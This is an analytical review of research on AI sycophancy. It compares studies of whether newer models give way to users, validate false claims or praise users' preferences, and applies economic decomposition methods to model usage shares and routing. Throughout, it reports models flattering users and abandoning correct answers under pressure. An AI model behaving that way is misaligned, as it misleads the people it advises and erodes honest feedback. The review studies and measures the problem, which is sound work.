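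Press reports made the first of these sound broader than it is. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a report in Nature, says that modern models more often approve of users' preferences. The headline of Gubailovsky's article in the Russian magazine TechInsider said that AI models flatter more and more. More than half of the findings on sycophancy and deception had faded, but a reader of these reports could easily conclude that sycophancy in general is rising.

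Queen and Zou published the work online without peer review. Turner (2026), in a blog post also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, thinks that was sensible because the results might have been out of date by the time reviewers finished. With 50 trend lines, a few could rise by chance. The increase in praise is worth taking seriously because retests usually make effects look smaller, but it is based on one finding and needs testing with new prompts.

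### Why the results differ

The four studies use "sycophancy" for several behaviors. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and sorted the behaviors along two dimensions. A model can defer to a user's position, such as a factual claim or an opinion, or flatter and comfort the user as a person. It can do either explicitly, or implicitly through framing, omission and tone. Of the 70 papers, 44 studied models that openly give in on verifiable claims, and only one studied implicit deference to a user's abilities or character, such as quietly lowering the standard for someone's work.

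The results fit into this scheme roughly as follows.

| Study | What counts as sycophancy | Type | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Arguments tilted towards the user's leaning | Position, mostly implicit | No significant trend since 2024 |
| Parikh, "right?" | More agreement when the user asks for it | Position, explicit | From agreement to resistance |
| Parikh, four-turn scenes | Giving way under pressure | Mostly position, explicit | Less common |
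| Keough | Validating false claims, bad plans or the user's talents | Mixed | Up, then down |
| Queen and Zou, challenges | Abandoning a correct answer | Position, explicit | Largely gone |
| Queen and Zou, praise | Praise that follows the user's preference | Closer to person, explicit | More common |

Sycophancy has declined most clearly in explicit agreement with a user's position, the form that researchers have studied most. Developers may have improved what they had tests for, although the studies can't confirm this. Reducing agreement doesn't necessarily reduce praise. Ye and colleagues cite Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), who found that the two are separable inside a model and that researchers can increase or decrease each independently.

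A company's claim and an outside test can disagree because they cover different behaviors, as GPT-5 shows. OpenAI reported that it had made changes to reduce sycophancy, but GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark that looks for validation and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing in open-ended advice. Differences in what tests measure also help explain Gemini's contradictory rankings. It was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic in *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which tested responses to rebuttals in mathematics and medicine. Across all models in that study, sycophancy occurred in 58.19% of cases.

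Experts disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Of the 106 surveyed by Ye and colleagues, 94.3% agreed that it is a significant problem in current systems. Most considered flattery sycophantic, but they were divided over softened feedback and avoided criticism. A developer that replaced open flattery with tactful omissions could therefore improve its models' scores on some tests without making them much more candid.

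A count of how often models give way, sometimes called a flip rate, can hide how sure a model was to begin with, which Yao and colleagues described as its initial lead. If newer models are more certain that 5 × 9 = 45, some of the decline that Parikh measured could be a by-product of better arithmetic.

The second is what the model says while it holds firm. One user in Keough's tests wanted support for claiming 90% of a house as a home office. The model's answer counted as a refusal, but the model also said it could "absolutely validate the spirit of your protest," and a human rater gave the answer 5 out of 5 for sycophancy. Keough found that whether the model refused or complied explained only 29% of the variation in the judge's sycophancy scores, partly because many prompts asked for nothing harmful, so there was nothing to refuse. Nearly one answer in five counted as a refusal and still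 scored 3 or higher.

Taken together, the studies don't suggest that models are becoming more sycophantic in general. Newer models seem better at keeping to a correct answer and resisting an obvious request for agreement, but they may also be quicker to praise what the user already likes. It is uncertain whether their advice is becoming more one-sided, but any change since 2024 has probably been small.

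### What the shape of a series says about its cause

Conlon and Schwardmann's nearly flat trend is compatible with strong selection, weak selection or none, because training against sycophancy could offset the effect of selection. If user ratings added three points of sycophancy to each new version and training removed three, a tester would see no trend and might wrongly conclude that ratings have no effect. Sycophancy would start to climb as soon as the company dropped that training.

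One would expect sycophancy to rise steadily if a company kept choosing the slightly more agreeable candidate model. But it would also rise if managers asked for a somewhat friendlier assistant every time, or if it grew along with some other quality that developers were improving. A steady decline, like the one in Parikh's "right?" test, is more informative about selection. If user feedback was pushing those models towards agreement, something else had a stronger effect in the opposite direction, which could have been deliberate training, growing skill or leaked prompts. Parikh can't separate these possibilities, because newer models also differ from older ones in size, price tier and training recipe.

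A single jump in sycophancy suggests a particular event, such as a new reward signal, a new base model or an edited system prompt. Investigators can use the date of the jump to decide which records to look for. Selection could still be the cause, since a single A/B test can also produce a jump. Gradual change can also look like a jump if testers see only some of the versions. For example, if a company makes ten small updates between two snapshots and each adds one point, outsiders see a ten-point jump. If many unrelated models jump on the day a laboratory changes the judge it uses to score them, the new judge is the more likely cause.

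Gemini's sycophancy scores rose in generation 2.5 and fell in 3.0, but the scores alone can't show why. User feedback may have made 2.5 more sycophantic, and Google may have noticed and corrected it in 3.0. Or the 2.5 training recipe may have had a side effect that the next recipe happened to lack. Keough suggests that the stronger reasoning of 2.5 Pro served to justify agreement, which would make the rise a by-product, but he did not test this. In six of the seven categories, 2.5 Pro scored higher than both 2.0 Flash and 3.0 Flash. Such a broad rise fits a general side effect better than a decision to make the model more complimentary, though a reward signal that favored every kind of agreement would produce the same pattern.

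The GPT, Claude and Qwen lineages all went from positive to negative in Parikh's "right?" test, so a decision at one company is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Their developers may have read the same research and trained against the same benchmarks, which would be design. They may also have copied text from one another or responded to users with similar tastes. All three lineages became more capable, and all three may have learned from the same public prompts. The parallel movement points to causes that the companies share, but those include every main type of cause. If the companies borrowed from one another, the three lineages also provide less evidence than three independent experiments would.

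Parikh's codebook for the four-turn scenes has 17 codes for how models hold firm or give way, and six of them vary by company in a way that release date doesn't explain. Anthropic's models tend to name the user's feelings, warn of consequences and offer an alternative. Google's cite their own nature or rules three times as often as the average model, while OpenAI's warn less than most. These differences persisted even as the companies' models all began to give way less often at roughly the same time. The shared trend suggests a common cause, but the persistent differences suggest that something within each company also matters, such as a written guideline or training data carried over from one version to the next.

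## How much of a trend comes from users moving between models?

Parikh, Keough and their colleagues compared sycophancy across versions, giving a rarely used model as much weight as a popular one. Their results describe the available models, but what people encounter also depends on which of those models they use. Economists who study productivity have the same problem. An industry becomes more productive when its factories improve, but also when production moves from less productive factories to more productive ones, and economists have developed ways to separate the two effects.

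### The terms of the split

Let s be a model's usage share, which is the fraction of all use that goes to it. Let z be its trait level, such as the fraction of tests in which it agrees with a mistaken user. The trait level that users meet on average is the sum over all models of share times trait:

Z = Σ s·z

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, start from the same sum, with factories in place of models and productivity in place of the trait. They then compare two dates. Write 0 for the earlier date, 1 for the later one and Δ for the change between them. For a model in use at both dates, share times trait changes by

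s₁z₁ − s₀z₀ = s₀Δz + z₀Δs + ΔzΔs

The first part is the change in the trait at the old share, the second is the change in share at the old trait level, and the third is the product of the two changes. A new model adds s₁z₁ to the average, and a withdrawn one subtracts s₀z₀.

One more step makes the parts easier to interpret. Shares add up to 1 at both dates, so all the gains and losses in share cancel out. One can therefore subtract Z₀ times each change in share without altering the total, which leaves five terms:

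| Term | Formula | Summed over |
|---|---|---|
| Within | s₀Δz | Models in use at both dates |
| Between | (z₀ − Z₀)Δs | Models in use at both dates |
| Cross | ΔzΔs | Models in use at both dates |
| Entry | s₁(z₁ − Z₀) | New models |
| Exit | −s₀(z₀ − Z₀) | Withdrawn models |

Without the subtraction, new models would seem to raise the average whenever they had a larger share than the models they replaced, even if the old and new models were equally sycophantic. Foster and colleagues found this flaw in nearly all the earlier methods that dealt with entry.

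### A worked example

Lineage A starts with 60% of all use and agrees with mistaken users in 30% of tests. Its developer then releases a version that agrees in 40%, and A's share falls to 50%. Lineage B agrees in 50% of tests throughout, and its share rises from 40% to 50%.

The average starts at 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.38 and ends at 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.45, a rise of 7 points. No lineage enters or leaves, so three terms account for all of it:

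- Within: 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06
- Between: (0.30 − 0.38) × (−0.1) + (0.50 − 0.38) × 0.1 = 0.008 + 0.012 = 0.02
- Cross: 0.10 × (−0.1) + 0 × 0.1 = −0.01

Both lineages contribute to the between term, because A was below the average and lost share while B was above it and gained.

If A had changed and the shares had stayed the same, the average would have risen by 6 points, to 0.44. If the shares had moved and A had stayed the same, it would have risen by 2 points, to 0.40. Together these make 8 points, one more than the actual rise, because the first calculation applies A's extra agreement to 60% of all use, but A's share had fallen to half by the end. The negative cross term subtracts that extra point.

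The Price equation, the counterpart used in biology, has no cross term. In the form given earlier, the number of successors w is here each lineage's growth in share, s₁/s₀, which is 0.5/0.6 = 0.833 for A and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for B. The averages are weighted by starting share, so w̄ is 1 and drops out.

- Selection: Cov(w, z) = (0.6 × 0.833 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 1.25 × 0.50) − 0.38 = 0.02
- Change within lineages: E(w·Δz) = 0.6 × 0.833 × 0.10 = 0.05

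The equation weights A's change by its final share, so the 0.05 combines the within and cross terms. Biologists call the covariance "selection" regardless of why the shares changed. The 0.02 would be the same whether users moved to B because of a price cut or because many prefer a model that agrees with them.

Foster and colleagues prefer the five-term split but also use one that weights each change by the average of the old and new shares. For A and B, it gives 0.055 within and 0.015 between, with the overlap divided between the two terms. They include it because it is less sensitive to measurement error, which matters when traits and shares are calculated from the same records. For example, if a log counts some of a model's messages twice, the model's share looks too large and its rate of sycophantic replies per message looks too small. Such errors tend to make the within term too high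 and the cross term too low. Scoring the models on a separate, fixed test avoids the problem.

The economists Olley and Pakes (1996) took each date by itself. As Foster and colleagues describe the method, it splits the weighted average into the simple average of all models and a term that is positive when use is concentrated on models with high trait levels:

Z = z̄ + Σ (s − s̄)(z − z̄)

For A and B, the simple average plus the concentration term is 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38 on the first date and 0.45 + 0 = 0.45 on the second. The simple average rises by 5 points and the concentration term by 2. These match the Price equation's figures only because A and B end with equal shares. This method doesn't require deciding which model descends from which, but for the same reason it can't show what new and withdrawn models contributed.

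### One lineage or two versions?

So far A has counted as one model that changed. Suppose the testers instead treat its two versions as separate models, one that leaves and one that enters. B is then the only model in use at both dates, and its trait has not changed.

- Within: 0
- Between: (0.50 − 0.38) × 0.1 = 0.012
- Cross: 0
- Entry: 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.38) = 0.01
- Exit: −0.6 × (0.30 − 0.38) = 0.048

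The total is still 7 points, but the within term has fallen from 6 points to zero, and the largest contribution now comes from the withdrawal of the old version. With the same data, one researcher could report that most of the rise came from change within models, and another that none of it did. The second result is guaranteed because a version that stays the same can't contribute to a within term.

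The entry term also depends on what newcomers are compared with. The new A is slightly above the old average, so it adds a point. Some economists instead compare both entering and exiting models with the ones that stay. Here only B stays, at 0.50, so entry contributes 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.50) = −0.05 and exit contributes 0.6 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.12. The new A's contribution is therefore positive relative to the old average and negative relative to B, and both results are correct.

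| Method | Within | Between | Cross | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shares, A as one lineage | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.01 | none | none |
| Price equation, A as one lineage | 0.05 | 0.02 | none | none | none |
| Average shares, A as one lineage | 0.055 | 0.015 | none | none | none |
| Starting shares, A as two versions | 0 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.048 |
| Same, compared with continuing models | 0 | none | none | −0.05 | 0.12 |

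Lineages are the better unit for studying how a developer's training changed its assistant, because most users of the old version receive the new one. Versions are better for studying which models people keep using when several are available. But it can be hard to decide which models belong to a lineage. In August 2025, GPT-5 replaced five models as the default in ChatGPT for signed-in users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). They included GPT-4o, an everyday chat model, and o3, which reasoned at length before answering. A researcher who treats GPT-5 as the successor of GPT-4o alone will measure a different change from one who averages over all five.

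The length of time between the two dates also matters. In the American manufacturing data that Foster and colleagues review, plants that closed within a year had employed only 2% of workers at the start, while plants that closed within ten years had employed 28%. Entry and exit therefore account for more of the change in longer comparisons. AI models turn over far faster than factories. OpenRouter is a service that gives access to hundreds of models. Of the ten that processed the most text there in mid-September 2026, only two were still in the top ten in November.

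Economists have not settled on one method for separating improvement within plants from reallocation, the movement of activity between plants. In the studies that Foster and colleagues compare, improvement within plants explains from 23% to 100% of the growth in multifactor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs together. The range is partly due to differences in countries, periods and methods. In a later paper, Foster, Grim and colleagues find that reallocation plays a significant role under every method they try, but the size of that role varies. A percentage for "users moving between models" therefore means little without the unit, the dates and the formula.

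### The within term is not the same as design

The 6-point change within lineage A could come from a design choice made independently of the market, unintended selection through user ratings, or a design choice made in response to the market, such as copying B's manner to win users back. The formula gives 0.06 in all three cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

The within term also doesn't measure how much A's change raised the average. Suppose A's share would have dropped to 40% if its developer had left it unchanged. The average would then have reached 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.42. A's change added only 3 points to that, half the within term, because it also kept some users away from B, which was even more agreeable. Calculating this effect requires knowing how users would have responded to an unchanged A, which records of shares and scores don't show.

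The between term is just as easy to misread, because it can be nonzero even if no one switches models. If A keeps its 60 users while B grows from 40 to 60 because 20 new people sign up, the shares go from 60% and 40% to 50% each, as in the example. The term also doesn't show why the new users chose B. They may have been attracted by a particular feature, or B may have come with their phone.

### Who counts usage, and what they count

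Doing the calculation with real models requires knowing their shares. The most detailed public figures come from OpenRouter, which records the model its customers choose for each request. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had records of each request's time, model, length and cost, but not its text. A separate automatic classifier sorted about 0.25% of requests by topic, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt.

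Over those thirteen months, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, grew to account for about a third of all tokens. The share from Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2% in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Shifts this large could noticeably change the average trait level even if no model changed.

Role-playing, in which the model speaks as a character in a story or game, is the most suggestive case. Closed models, which are available only through their developers' services, handled about 70% of this traffic in May 2025 and 42% by late in the year. Aubakirova and colleagues think that open models attract these users partly because content filters restrict those models less, which would be market selection against refusals. The study did not measure refusals, but if open models refused such requests a hypothetical 20 percentage points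 less often, the 28-point shift in share would lower the average refusal rate by 0.28 × 20 = 5.6 points. Aubakirova and colleagues also mention that developers had adapted their open models to role-play, so users may have come for better characters.

The same multiplication can check any claim about users moving between models. The movement can change the average by at most the share of use that moved times the largest gap in trait level between the models involved. If 10% of use moved and the models differ by at most 20 points, the movement explains at most 2 points of a trend.

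OpenRouter also publishes current rankings that, unlike most other sources, list dated versions separately. In November 2026, for example, four dated versions of DeepSeek's Flash models, released between April and October, each received about 200 to 250 million requests in one week, counting only those in a 10,000-token size bracket. Customers who have to name a version often stay with an old one. The documentation for OpenRouter's *Daily token totals for top 50 models* describes a downloadable series with one row per version per day, plus one row for all remaining models combined.

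Usage shares depend on whether one counts tokens or requests, because token counts give long requests more weight. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, programming requests routinely exceed 20,000 input tokens because people submit whole files of code. One such request counts as much as 40 chat messages of 500 tokens each. This is part of the reason programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to over 50% late in the year. OpenRouter also warns that models differ in how much they write and in how they divide text into tokens. In its November data, jev-1.13 received 636 million requests in the 10,000-token bracket, more than any other version, but was not among the ten models with the most tokens.

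How usage is counted can change the result even for A and B. Suppose each receives half of all requests after A's update, but B's requests are three times as long. B then has 75% of tokens, and the average trait level is 0.475 when weighted by tokens, compared with 0.45 when weighted by requests. Requests or messages are the better count for sycophancy and refusals, since each one gives the model a chance to flatter or refuse. For agents, the number of completed tasks would be more informative, because one task can involve hundreds of requests.

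A larger problem is that OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) cover only traffic that passes through the service. They leave out requests that customers keep private, everything people do through a developer's own API, and ChatGPT use in OpenAI's app. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, objects that the data also miss models people run on their own computers. Aubakirova and colleagues concede this, and say that total use of small models may have grown even as their share on OpenRouter declined. OpenRouter's customers include many programmers who compare models as part of their work, so they probably switch more readily than the average chatbot app user.

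Other sources cover more people but record less about each one. Developers announce how many people use their products, but they choose when to do so and usually don't break the figures down by model. Firms that estimate web traffic count visits to sites such as chatgpt.com, but they can't tell from a visit which model answered. In business surveys, companies report whether they use AI and sometimes which developer's, but a company may not know which model version its software uses.

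| Source | Whom it covers | What it counts | Versions it can distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter's rankings | Customers of one service, minus private requests | Tokens and requests | Dated versions |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | The same service, to November 2025 | Tokens, spending, returning users | Named models |
| Developers' announcements | One company's users | Usually users | Rarely any |
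| Web traffic estimates | Visitors to websites | Visits | None |
| Business surveys | Companies that respond | Companies or employees | At best the supplier |

Even a precise model name may cover more than one version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a 28 May update that changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API without changing its name. Any resulting change in sycophancy would fall in the within term if the trend were split by model name, but in entry and exit if it were split by true version.

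### Shares that nobody chose

Many changes in a model's share of use have nothing to do with users' opinion of a trait, because people mostly use what the product gives them. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model such as o3 had to select it themselves. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes figures that Sam Altman released days after GPT-5 launched. The proportion of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and among Plus subscribers it had risen from 7% to 24%.

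OpenAI had introduced a router, a program that decides which model answers each message. "GPT-5" in ChatGPT was a fast model, a slower reasoning model and smaller versions of both that took over once a user reached a usage limit. The router considered the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools required and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Users' preferences can hardly have changed sevenfold in a few days, so the router probably caused most of the increase among free users. Users on the Plus plan could still select the reasoning model themselves, and some of their increase may reflect curiosity about a new product.

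Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported on the objections that followed. OpenAI soon restored some choice by adding manual modes alongside an automatic mode, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Altman expected most users to want the automatic mode. In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan, who then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected the reasoning model. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) dates the change to 11 December. OpenAI's stated reason, in a copy of the release note on the site Devicebase, was "to maximize choice". For paying users, automatic switching had become an option in the settings by March 2026, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker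 in ChatGPT* (2026).

Removing a router can produce a trend by itself. Suppose the fast model agrees with mistaken users in 40% of cases and the reasoning model does so in 20%. If the router sends 10% of messages to the reasoning model, the average rate of agreement is 38%. If only 1% of messages go there after the router is removed, the average rises to 39.8%, even though neither model has changed and no user has expressed a preference for agreement. Testing the two models separately would not reveal this rise, because each would score as before.

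A router can also move users between models in response to their preferences. OpenAI trained its router continually on signals that included how often users preferred a response, when they switched models and whether answers were correct. If users preferred the more flattering model's answers, training on the first signal would tend to make the router send that model more messages, and its share would grow without anyone choosing that outcome. This unintended selection would appear in the between term. If OpenAI instead sent more messages to the reasoning model to improve accuracy, and sycophancy fell as a result, the fall would be a by-product and would appear in the same term. OpenAI has not published how much weight each signal had.

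Routing also complicates this question because a router does not send models a random sample of messages. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test in which sensitive and emotional messages went to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed for them. According to his statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), the switch was temporary and happened message by message. A model that handles 3% of all messages might therefore handle most of the conversations in which sycophancy does the most harm. Multiplying its overall share by its average score would understate its importance.

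Developers move users between models most abruptly when they withdraw one. Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025), published the day after GPT-5 launched, noted that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, until then the default for most ChatGPT users. OpenAI restored it for paying users within days, then scheduled its second retirement for February 2026. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as the most popular choice. But only subscribers could use the model selector, so for everyone else popularity mostly reflected the default.

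Some retirements depend on users' earlier choices. In May 2026 OpenAI withdrew o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT as part of retiring what it called "older models with limited usage". Usage thus influenced which models stayed available, which is a form of market selection. But usage may have been low because OpenAI had placed those models in a menu that few people opened.

Making a model free can change both the number of users and what they ask for. When some consumer applications began to give away a model from Elon Musk's company xAI in late November 2025, the mix of requests changed sharply. Programming had often made up more than 80% of the model's tokens, but the shares for role-play, academic work and general technology questions then grew. A sycophancy score based on programming questions would have become less relevant to the model's users. This case suggests a larger effect of price than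 a comparison across the models on OpenRouter, where a price 10% lower went with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that demand is relatively insensitive to price, but cheap models are often weaker, so their comparison doesn't show what would happen if one model became cheaper and stayed equally good.

Habit also keeps shares stable. Most new users of a model on OpenRouter leave it within months, but about 40% of those who began with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active in their fifth month. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these models were the first to solve certain tasks, and that people then built their software around them. They could not read the requests, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, a customer may keep a model for its coding ability long after an update has made it more sycophantic, so a stable share would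 not show that customers like the change.

### Joining shares to scores

Parikh, Keough, Conlon and Schwardmann, and Queen and Zou score models' behavior but don't weight the scores by use. Aubakirova and colleagues count use without scoring behavior. None of them combines usage with behavior scores, though another published study may. The five studies' figures can't simply be multiplied together because they cover different models and periods.

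A small version of this study would be inexpensive. OpenRouter publishes daily token shares for the fifty most-used versions, and Parikh's inexpensive tests could supply the scores. Someone could score all fifty each month, which would preserve results for versions that later disappear, and publish the five terms with the raw data. If the unlisted models had 20% of tokens and their agreement rates could lie anywhere between 20 and 50%, the average would be uncertain by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. That is almost as large as the rise in the example of A and B, so the study would have to test some of the unlisted models too.

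The result would describe OpenRouter's customers. Describing the general public would require usage figures from the companies that run the main assistants, broken down by exact model version and type of conversation. The average would then be a double sum, Z = Σ Σ s·z, where s is the share of usage for one model and one type of conversation, and z is that model's score on a test of that type. The breakdown matters because people use different models for different work. More than 80% of Claude's tokens on OpenRouter in 2025 went to programming and technology, so Claude's high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships would barely affect the OpenRouter average, but it could matter a great deal in Anthropic's own app. The tests should also use the app's system prompt and memory, since API scores can differ from what app users see.

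Companies could also log whether the user, a default setting or a router picked the model for each message. Researchers could then split the between term by how the model was picked. Suppose that A lost 7 of its 10 points of share because an office program made B its default assistant, and the other 3 because some users deliberately switched. Of the 2 points that the between term contributes to the rise in sycophancy, 1.4 would come from the new default and 0.6 from users' choices. To find out whether those users chose B for its agreeableness, researchers would still have to ask them or run an experiment in which the two assistants differ only in agreeableness.

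## Do users reward sycophancy?

Several teams have compared assistants that differed mainly in how agreeable they were, and the results look contradictory. In one set of experiments, people trusted the sycophantic assistant more and said they were more likely to use it again. In another, people found the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The experiments compared different levels of sycophancy, which explains much of the conflict.

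### The slope between a trait and success

A trait spreads by selection only if variants with more of it do better. The slope of this relationship is the gain in ratings, return visits or usage share per unit increase in the trait. Suppose 51% of users return the next week to an assistant that agrees with mistaken users in 30% of tests, and 52% return to one that agrees in 40%. The return rate rises by 1 percentage point for a 10-point increase in agreement, so the slope is 0.1.

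This number describes users' taste for agreement only if the assistants are otherwise alike. If the agreeable one were also faster, and speed alone added 10 points, the return rates would be 51% and 62% and the slope would seem to be 1.1. Researchers can avoid the mistake by varying nothing but agreement, or by measuring speed as well and estimating both effects together:

w = a + βz + γx

Here w is success, z is the trait and x is speed. β is the slope for the trait with speed held fixed, and γ is the slope for speed. The covariance in the Price equation mixes the two:

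Cov(w, z) = β·Var(z) + γ·Cov(x, z)

The variance, Var(z), measures how much the variants differ in the trait. The last term is the part of agreeable assistants' success that comes from their speed. This part disappears once rivals offer less agreeable assistants that are just as fast.

How much a slope changes a trait also depends on what the developer does with the results. The four candidates from the earlier example agree in 28, 32, 36 and 40% of tests, a variance of 20. With a slope of 0.1 and an average return rate of 50%, average agreement would rise by only 0.1 × 20 / 50 = 0.04 points if each candidate's share of use grew in proportion to its return rate. It would rise by 6 points if the developer released the candidate with the highest return rate and dropped the others. In the second case, a tiny slope has the same effect as a steep one, provided the test is large enough to identify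 that candidate.

Telling the 40% candidate from the 36% one requires detecting a 0.4-point difference in return visits, which takes about 120,000 users per candidate. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to a figure that *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* cites. OpenAI could therefore act on slopes too small for any academic experiment to detect.

### Approval compared with condemnation

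Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, provide the best-known evidence that users reward sycophancy. They first measured how often 11 models approve of what a person has done or plans to do. On general advice questions, human advisers approved in 39% of cases, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. In Reddit disputes where the community had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

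The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either approved of their behavior or criticized it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past over eight rounds of live chat. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and reported 6 to 9% more trust. They also rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. In the live chat, that likelihood rating was 0.61 points higher on a seven-point scale.

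One of the experiments varied tone separately from approval, and a warm, human-sounding style made little difference to these ratings, so people seem to have rewarded the approval itself. Many didn't recognize it as flattery and described the sycophantic assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

The comparison assistant was unusually harsh. According to the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants in the live chat brought their own conflicts, and the researchers had looked for ambiguous ones, so this assistant condemned people who may have behaved reasonably. The sycophantic assistant approved of users about as often as leading commercial models do. The experiment therefore compares users' responses to condemnation with their responses to the level of approval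 they already get. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval.

The conclusion that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy is convincing for a developer considering a much blunter assistant. The experiments don't show that a developer would gain users by making its assistant more flattering.

### More flattery than usual

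To test whether users reward sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,510 American adults to make ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before most of the decisions, participants talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. The chatbot followed either an ordinary system prompt or the same prompt with one added sentence telling it to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The added sentence raised the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the participant's leaning from 62% to 77%.

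Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later conversation (p < 0.10). The 95% confidence interval for that effect is about −3.1 to +0.1 points, so any positive effect in this setting is probably very small.

All these effects are small. Participants who had talked to GPT-5.2 were 5.6 points more likely to want the same chatbot again than those who had talked to the older GPT-4o. That difference is nearly four times the effect of the extra flattery, so a developer that wants people to return would probably gain more from improving the model than from changing how agreeable it is.

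### A preferred level

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of validation that people like best. Call that level z*. A simple curve with a peak there is

w = a − b(z − z*)²

and its slope is −2b(z − z*). Users reward more of the trait below z* and less of it above z*, and near z* they hardly react to small changes. On this account Cheng and colleagues measured the rising side of the curve, while Conlon and Schwardmann measured a stretch at or just past the top.

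*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) supports the idea with a later experiment that tested four levels side by side. GPT-5.4-mini was given either no special instructions or one of three personas. Each of 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day week, with one of the four versions. The first two columns below come from automated tests of the personas. The others show participants' ratings of them on five-point scales, as differences from the model with no special instructions.

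| Persona | Accepts the user's framing | Correct after repeated challenges | Satisfaction | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 82% | −0.64 | −0.78 |
| Ordinary | 50% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 45% | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 9% | −0.12 | +0.03 |

Between the objective persona and the ordinary model, satisfaction rises by about 0.2 points for every ten points of accepted framing. It doesn't rise further with the two sycophantic personas, and none of their differences from the ordinary model is statistically significant. The study had about 50 people per persona, too few to detect a decline as small as the one Conlon and Schwardmann found. Naveed and Fain told the objective persona to stay respectful, but its manner may still have differed, so they can't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked how it contradicted them.

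If users prefer a certain level of sycophancy, z*, market pressure would make blunt models more agreeable, but the rise would slow near z*. This is another possible explanation for the lack of a clear trend since 2024 in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 54 models. In that case, a developer that reduces sycophancy well below z* should expect complaints.

The level of sycophancy that people like best may not be good for them. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the ordinary model gave up many correct answers that the objective persona kept. Cheng and colleagues found that people who had received approval were 10 to 28% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

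### Comfort and information

The level of sycophancy people prefer probably depends on what they want from a conversation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to discuss a personal situation briefly with three unlabeled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic assistant, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely than other participants to say that their chosen assistant had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

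Feeling understood matters less when the question is how to divide a budget between two goods. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more eager to consult a chatbot on problems with a correct answer than on moral ones, so most of them seem to have wanted information. Conlon and Schwardmann expect validation to have stronger effects on choices that involve a person's identity or ego.

The difference in subject does not fully explain the conflicting results either. Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral assistant by having a model remove validating language from the assistant's replies. This probably left it less validating than a commercial assistant, so their result could also come from the rising side of the curve. None of these experiments compares an ordinary assistant with a more sycophantic one in conversations about a personal conflict, which would show whether z* is higher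 in those conversations.

In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people showed no sign of tiring of flattery over three weeks. The 1,364 participants were assigned to one of three assistants or to a control group without one, and those with an assistant discussed personal dilemmas with it twelve times. Users of the sycophantic assistant kept finding it more helpful than users of the neutral one found theirs, and they felt increasingly understood. People might still tire of flattery over a longer period, or if it were stronger.

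### What people say and what they do

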